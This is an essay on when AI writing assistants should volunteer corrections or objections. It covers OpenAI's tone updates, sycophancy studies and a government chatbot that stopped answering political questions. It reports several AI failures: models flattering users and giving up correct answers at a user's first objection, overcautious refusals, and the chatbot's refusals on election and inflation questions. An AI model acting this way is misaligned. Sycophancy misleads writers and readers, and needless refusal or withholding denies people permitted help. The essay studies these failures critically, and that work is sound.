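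The new answer is clearly better for an archer. The old one was overcautious rather than moralizing, since it contained no ethical judgment of archery or the user. It may also show a drawback of safe completion. GPT-5.2 Instant explained its limits and offered alternatives, as OpenAI wants models to do, but it did so at length for a request that didn't need limits.

In another example, a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant's reply began with the unsolicited reassurance "you're not broken". OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant goes straight to the answer without this, but the new model's reply still contains reassurance, in less intrusive wording. Its first sentence says that people's difficulties there don't usually mean "there's something wrong with them", and it later describes the situation as "Not a personal failure."

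OpenAI's announcement gives figures for factual accuracy but not for moralizing or unnecessary refusals. On questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, false statements fell by 26.8 percent when the model could search the web and by 19.7 percent when it couldn't. On conversations in which users had reported factual errors, they fell by 22.5 percent with web search and 9.6 percent without it. OpenAI could have measured preachiness in much the same way, by collecting conversations that users had flagged as preachy and comparing the two models' answers.

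There may be good reasons for the gap. OpenAI notes that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks", and a developer can reasonably fix an obvious irritation before it can measure it precisely. In the system card, OpenAI describes the new model's safety measures as largely the same as those for GPT-5.2 Instant, which suggests it could improve the tone without a major change in safety policy. Even so, one chosen example can't show how often the new model lectures people.

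The announcement gives even less evidence about feedback on writing. OpenAI calls GPT-5.3 Instant a stronger writing partner that can help with "refining a passage", but its example is a new poem about a retiring mailman. The announcement doesn't show the model editing an opinion column or correcting a draft without changing its claims.

### What happened in later models

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone. It had already changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality in January 2026 and made its answers "more measured and grounded" in February. Two weeks after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, it reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". In May, it made GPT-5.5 Instant more natural in everyday conversation and less prone to overly long answers. OpenAI did not mention moralizing or report any measure of it in its notes on these later updates or on the July release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

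That silence could mean OpenAI considers the problem solved, or that other complaints became more pressing. Users can no longer easily check, because OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.2 Instant for retirement from ChatGPT on 3 June 2026.

Anthropic listed unrequested moralizing as a fault when it wrote Claude's constitution. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out months later, and both did worse than their predecessors on the "wet blanket" measure in Anthropic's published tone scores. That measure also covers other faults, but the results suggest that a written rule doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

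## When should an assistant disagree without being asked?

An assistant that never volunteered a comment would never moralize unasked, but it would also correct the punctuation in a column without mentioning a wrong date. Developers tell their models not to lecture, but also not to withhold information the writer would want. These instructions conflict whenever a draft contains something doubtful that the writer didn't ask about.

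Suppose a columnist asks an assistant to proofread an argument against nuclear power. The columnist dates the Chernobyl disaster to 1996 instead of 1986, writes that it will eventually kill 90,000 people, and concludes that no generation has the right to leave its waste to the next. Some campaigners have estimated roughly that death toll, but UN agencies have put it at a few thousand. The assistant could comment on the factual error, the disputed claim or the value judgment, and the case for doing so differs for each.

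### The case for silence

One objection to unsolicited disagreement is that the text belongs to the writer. OpenAI calls its assistant a tool for empowering users, and keeps as many of its rules as possible easy to override because it doesn't want to be paternalistic. A columnist may have reasons that the assistant can't see, and is accountable for what gets published. The best reply is that writers can ignore a note, but can't act on one they never got. That is convincing for a one-line note about 1986, but less so for moral comments, because a writer who rejects them still has to read them, possibly on every draft.

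An assistant's mistakes can also affect more writers than an editor's, because many writers use the same model. Suppose 10,000 writers use the same correct figure, and each has a human editor with an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly challenging it. About 200 writers will be wrongly challenged. If all 10,000 instead use one model that has learned the wrong figure, nearly all of them may be challenged, and the correct figure could become rare in print. A model with a slight bias against angry prose, used by hundreds of millions of people, could likewise make a great deal of prose less angry.

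But an assistant's silence has the same reach as its comments. If 10,000 writers repeat a popular false statistic and the model never flags it, the error gets into print 10,000 times. This is a stronger argument for factual comments than for moral ones, because a writer can check a date against a source but can't check a moral verdict that way.

People also worry that an assistant with a hidden agenda could mislead the public using only accurate corrections, by querying errors that help one side and ignoring those that help the other. No single columnist would notice, because each sees only their own corrections. One reply is that silence can serve an agenda too, and comments can at least be inspected. Researchers can submit paired drafts, one favoring each side, and compare the number of queries each receives.

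### The case for speaking

A columnist who asks for a proofread and gets back a clean page may assume that the page is fine. An assistant that noticed a wrong date and didn't mention it would leave the columnist with a false impression. But silence about facts misleads only a writer who expected a fact check. Flagging one date can also mislead, because the columnist may conclude that the assistant has checked all the others. The assistant can prevent this by saying that it hasn't checked them.

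Readers also have a stake, and they had no say in what the writer asked for. If a health column recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, a request for a quick proofread shouldn't stop the assistant from pointing that out. But opponents of almost any opinion can say it harms people. A supporter of nuclear power could object that a column against it will prolong the burning of coal, and an opponent could object that a column in favor invites another Chernobyl. An assistant that acted on such reasoning would lecture both columnists. Potential harm to readers is the strongest reason to speak up when it follows directly from a factual mistake, such as a wrong dose or a false accusation against a named person.

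A good human editor would also speak up, at least about the date. However, an editor usually knows the publication and its readers, and loses clients by being tiresome. An assistant often knows nothing about either, and a writer who finds it tiresome may be using it because their employer pays for it. The comparison still helps show what to leave alone, since an editor who queried 1996 would normally say nothing about whether the columnist is right about future generations.

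### A date, a death toll and a duty

The arguments for staying silent about the date are weak. The columnist would want to know, anyone can check it, and the correction favours neither side of the nuclear debate. The main risk is that the assistant is wrong, so it should query the date rather than change it.

The death toll is a harder case. Estimates differ partly because researchers count different populations and make different assumptions about low doses of radiation, so the assistant would be wrong to "correct" 90,000 to 4,000. It could help the columnist by noting that 90,000 is far above the UN agencies' figure and needs a source, because a hostile reader will make the same point. But it should apply the same standard to a column in favour of nuclear power that gives only the lowest estimate. If it can't do both, it would be fairer to comment on neither.

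Models are also less reliable on disputed evidence than on textbook facts. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report on tests of up to 33 models. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88 to 96 percent of textbook-style climate questions correctly. When they had to decide whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim, the strongest were right only 71 to 77 percent of the time. So a model that knows the date of a climate treaty may still misjudge, about one time in four, whether a study supports the columnist's argument.

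The models had even more trouble judging whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. They averaged 33.8 percent, and EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) notes that random guessing would score 33.3. The correct answers came from a climate simulator called En-ROADS, so they depend on its assumptions. Still, if a columnist claimed that a carbon tax makes subsidies pointless, these models probably wouldn't offer a useful correction unprompted.

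In a comparison of five models, average accuracy was 88.6 percent in English and 78.3 percent in Swahili, so an assistant that volunteers comments equally often in both languages will probably give Swahili writers more bad ones.

If the columnist asked only for a proofread, the assistant should not dispute the column's conclusion about waste and future generations, because no source could show that it is mistaken. A philosopher might object that the same principle would condemn burning coal, which also leaves waste. The assistant should raise that objection if the columnist asked for criticism.

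### When assistants agree too easily

Researchers have studied excessive agreement far more than unwanted objection. In one of the earliest experiments, described in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. They left each text unchanged and varied what the user said about it, for instance "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The feedback was more positive when users said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when they said they disliked it.

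A writer who said they were proud of a draft would therefore have heard less about its faults than one who submitted it without comment. The models are now very old, so the experiment is not a guide to current assistants. It also varied people's opinion of the text, not their politics. Still, it shows that a writer can get more honest feedback by leaving out who wrote the draft and how they feel about it.

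Sycophancy reached millions of people on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise bad ideas and endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. The company later said that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, and its release tests did not measure sycophancy.

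The episode suggests that an assistant shouldn't rely on users' immediate approval to decide when to object. People may enjoy hearing that a draft is superb and regret it only once the draft is in print. An expert's comment published by Science Media Centre Spain describes a study of this effect, in which constant reassurance made people more confident in their ideas and less likely to correct mistakes, yet they preferred and trusted the systems that reassured them.

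*ELEPHANT* (2025), by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, extends the idea of sycophancy from facts to personal advice. According to eMarketer, it tests for emotional validation, moral endorsement, indirect language, advice to cope passively and acceptance of the user's framing. GPT-4o was the most sycophantic model tested and Gemini 1.5 Flash the least. The others included Claude Sonnet 3.7 and open models from Meta and Mistral. In a later version, the researchers presented moral conflicts from each side in turn. In 48 percent of cases, the models told both the wronged person and the person at fault that they had done nothing wrong.

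This result applies to some writing tasks but not others. If someone asks whether an angry letter to a neighbour is fair, reassurance is useless from an assistant that would have reassured the neighbour too. But a proofreader should accept the user's framing, which *ELEPHANT* counts as a fault. An assistant trained to score well on that measure in every conversation might question the premises of a column it was only asked to proofread.

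In the UNESCO and UCL report, researchers disputed 15 models' correct answers to climate questions, starting with simple disagreement and moving on to claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Every model gave way on some answers, and researchers got some to endorse claims such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

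The models gave up roughly a third of their correct answers in total when the researchers disputed them. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection, so the models would have given up about a quarter of their correct answers at that point.

In the first round, the user offered nothing except disagreement, so the models had no new evidence to justify changing their answers. Changing an answer in response to new evidence in the later rounds may be reasonable, even if the evidence proves to be fake, because a model often can't check it. EconoTimes reports that UNESCO attributes the pattern to training that rewards agreement, though the experiment didn't test the cause.

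The result means that an assistant may withdraw a correct query after an irritated reply. If the columnist answers "I'm fairly sure it was 1996", an assistant that behaved like these models might apologise and drop the correction. The columnist would then be worse off than if the assistant had never mentioned the date, because they would believe that someone had checked it.

Making assistants gentler may make this worse. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The warm models were about 40 percent more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and lost the most accuracy when users expressed sadness or other emotions. The researchers' summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of the claim that coughing prevents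 a heart attack. Most models identify it as a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

The researchers also trained models to sound colder, and these stayed as accurate as the originals. A developer could apparently remove reassurance from an assistant's answers without making them less accurate, but adding it to make corrections less annoying could lead to fewer corrections. Both findings concern answers to questions, and the experiment didn't test requests for edits.

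An assistant can also correct users less because of what it knows about them. Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) describes a test in which the campaign group presented chatbots with invented users who seemed open to such claims. A columnist whose saved profile is full of sceptical questions about climate science might therefore get fewer questions about the facts in a draft than a stranger with the same draft, but would probably need them more.

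### The government chatbot that stopped answering

An operator can also stop an assistant from correcting people. On 29 September 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a US government website built around a chatbot that bases its answers on official sources. On its first day, the chatbot contradicted many of Trump's claims. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that when users asked about Trump's statement that tens of thousands of farms had gone bankrupt under President Biden, the chatbot replied that there were 139 farm bankruptcies of the relevant legal type in 2023.

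The next day, the chatbot declined to answer some of the same questions. CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale had reported the first day's corrections, including its statement that Biden won the 2020 election. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reports that Dale wrote on social media on the Wednesday that the chatbot would no longer answer questions on the election, inflation and "numerous other topics". The news agency AFP also found a change. When asked about fraud in 2020, the chatbot said it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to AFP's report in New Vision, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

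The reports conflict on how the chatbot handled questions about inflation. Dale got no answer on the Wednesday, while AFP's reporters got a firm "No" when they asked about Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. Dale and AFP may have worded their questions differently or asked at different times. By Legum's account, the chatbot had also been inconsistent on launch day, correcting a claim about grocery prices in the morning, refusing to answer in the afternoon and answering similar questions again by the evening.

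Dale concluded that the administration appeared to have changed the chatbot. AFP reported that it was unclear whether anyone had changed the settings, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site. The timing and formal wording of the refusal make a deliberate change plausible, but the evidence doesn't prove that there was one or that it was meant to protect the president.

People had requested these corrections by asking directly whether the claims were true, which makes the refusals harder to defend. A speechwriter who asked the chatbot to check a draft about the 2020 election would presumably have got the same refusal. Refusing to state an election result benefits those who deny it, even though declining "political commentary" sounds neutral.

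OpenAI gives companies broad freedom to restrict its models because it trusts that those that limit users too much will lose out in an open market. America.gov illustrates a weakness in that reasoning, though it used technology from Google and Elon Musk's companies, not OpenAI. A columnist who discovers that a commercial editing tool hides corrections can stop using it, but people who want an official answer from the government can't get one elsewhere.

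### A flat Earth and a resignation letter

Two examples in OpenAI's *Model Spec* show how briefly an assistant can disagree and how it can justify interrupting a task. In the flat-Earth example, OpenAI wants the assistant to state the scientific consensus once and then drop the subject, leaving the user free to disagree.

An essay defending a flat Earth would need different treatment from the conversation in the example. If its author asked for a proofread, a note that the Earth is round would be correct but almost useless, because the author has heard this before and wrote the essay to dispute it. It would be more useful to point out that the essay dates the first Moon landing to 1968 instead of 1969, since the author may still want the dates to be right.

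In the other example, a user who has told the assistant about a savings goal asks for a resignation letter. OpenAI approves of an answer that brings up the goal before writing the letter, and considers it a violation to write the letter without mentioning the goal. This seems to contradict the rule against overstepping, since the user didn't ask for a comment about money.

The best defence of the comment is that it relies on the user's own aim. The assistant points out that one thing the user wants may interfere with another, and resigning is hard to undo. It doesn't judge by its own standards whether quitting is wise or responsible. A moralizing version would say that people owe loyalty to their colleagues.

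OpenAI's preferred answer, which withholds the resignation letter to raise the user's savings goal first, seems too cautious. An adult who asks for a resignation letter probably knows that resigning will end their salary, and the savings goal may be out of date, particularly if it comes from a saved profile. The letter also has no effect until the user sends it, so withholding it prevents no harm and makes the user ask twice. The assistant could give the user the same information without the delay by writing the letter and adding one line about the savings goal below it.

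The same reasoning applies to feedback on opinion writing. If a columnist says a piece is for undecided voters and later asks for a sharper insult, the assistant could write one and add that it may put those readers off.

### One thousand drafts

Whether an assistant comments too much or too little depends on how many mistakes it catches and how many sound drafts it comments on. Suppose three assistants each proofread the same 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain a material error and 900 are sound. Assistant A comments on 80 of the drafts with errors and 220 of the sound ones. B comments on 50 with errors and 10 sound ones, and C on 80 and 10.

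| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Needless comments on 900 sound drafts | 220 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of comments that are right | 27% | 83% | 89% |
| Net benefit if a catch is worth 10 needless comments | 580 | 490 | 790 |
| Net benefit if a catch is worth 3 needless comments | 20 | 140 | 230 |

A developer who replaced A with B could report a 95 percent drop in needless comments, but writers would also publish 30 more errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a published error is than a needless comment, as the last two rows show. C is better than A and at least as good as B on every count, because it more accurately distinguishes drafts with errors from sound ones. Anthropic suggested that Claude Sonnet 5 became more discouraging as it became less sycophantic, which would be a move from B towards A.

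The same reasoning gives a rule for a single draft. Let *p* be the chance that the draft contains the material error the assistant suspects, *g* the gain from catching it, and *n* the nuisance of a needless comment. Saying nothing scores zero. A comment brings the gain with probability *p* and the nuisance with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is:

p × g − (1 − p) × n

The assistant should comment if this is above zero, which means p × g > (1 − p) × n. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives p × (g + n) > n, and therefore:

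comment if p > n / (g + n)

If catching an error matters nine times as much as avoiding a needless comment, the assistant should comment when the chance of an error is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10 percent. If the two matter equally, the threshold is 50 percent. An assistant can therefore be right to raise a doubt that is probably mistaken, as long as the error would be serious and the comment is short.

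The rule also explains the choice between A and B. Suppose A comments on every draft that B does, plus 240 more. Only 30 of the extra comments concern real errors, so each has a 12.5 percent chance of being right. They are worth making if the threshold is below 12.5 percent, which is the case when catching one real error does more good than seven needless comments do harm.

The threshold for disagreeing is lower when an error would harm readers. If that harm is *r*, the gain from catching the error rises from *g* to *g* + *r*. For a column that recommends a drug dose, *g* might be 9, *n* 1 and *r* 90, which lowers the threshold from 10 percent to 1 percent.

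The calculation treats every comment separately, but people learn from earlier ones, so an assistant has to keep its warnings rare for them to work. Nearly three in four of A's comments are needless. If writers responded by ignoring half of all A's comments, they would fix only 40 errors, fewer than with B, and would still have the extra comments on the screen.

The rule also needs a realistic value of *p*. The UNESCO and UCL results suggest that a model should lower *p* when the point depends on interpreting evidence, and perhaps when the draft is in a language it handles less well. A pure value judgment involves no factual error whose probability could be estimated, so the rule never justifies commenting on one. If a writer has said "only the commas, no notes", the assistant shouldn't comment on ordinary errors, whatever its estimate of *g*.

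### How to disagree

The form of a comment affects how much of a nuisance it is. With *g* at 9, increasing the nuisance from 1 to 3 raises the threshold from 10 to 25 percent. The same doubt may therefore justify one line below the text but not three paragraphs above it.

Doing the task first is usually the best way to limit the burden of an unrequested objection. A columnist who gets the corrected text first can read the note or skip it, without having to get past an objection to see whether the assistant did any work. But the assistant should first point out any error that would spoil the task itself. If the columnist asks for a headline built around the date of the disaster and has written 1996 instead of 1986, the assistant should mention the mistake before offering five headlines.

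Comments should also stay out of the edited text. A bracketed query in the middle of a sentence shows where the problem is, but a hurried writer can paste it into the published version. A note below the text avoids both this risk and a silent change to the date. For the nuclear column, it could read: "You give 1996 for Chernobyl, but it was 1986. I left it unchanged and haven't checked the other figures."

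The assistant should make its point once. Repeating it in the next reply or on the next draft annoys the user without telling them anything new. But the assistant shouldn't withdraw the point without a reason. If the columnist insists on 1996 without giving a reason, the assistant can say that the date is still 1986 and move on to the next request. If the columnist produces a source, the assistant should look at it and be ready to change its answer. This rule would have spared the ChatGPT user who reported an hour of argument about a message to a dating site most of that argument, and the climate researchers would have seen far fewer correct answers withdrawn.

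Finally, the assistant should label an opinion as an opinion. "Chernobyl was in 1986" and "this ending is unfair to engineers" look equally authoritative in a list of corrections, and a writer may accept the second because the first was right. Writing "some readers may feel" is not much better if the assistant has no particular readers in mind, because it is then presenting its own judgment as a prediction about readers. If the writer has asked for criticism, putting the opinion on a separate line that begins "This is a matter of judgment" is more honest and makes it easier to reject. If the writer asked only for a proofread, the assistant can usually leave the opinion out.
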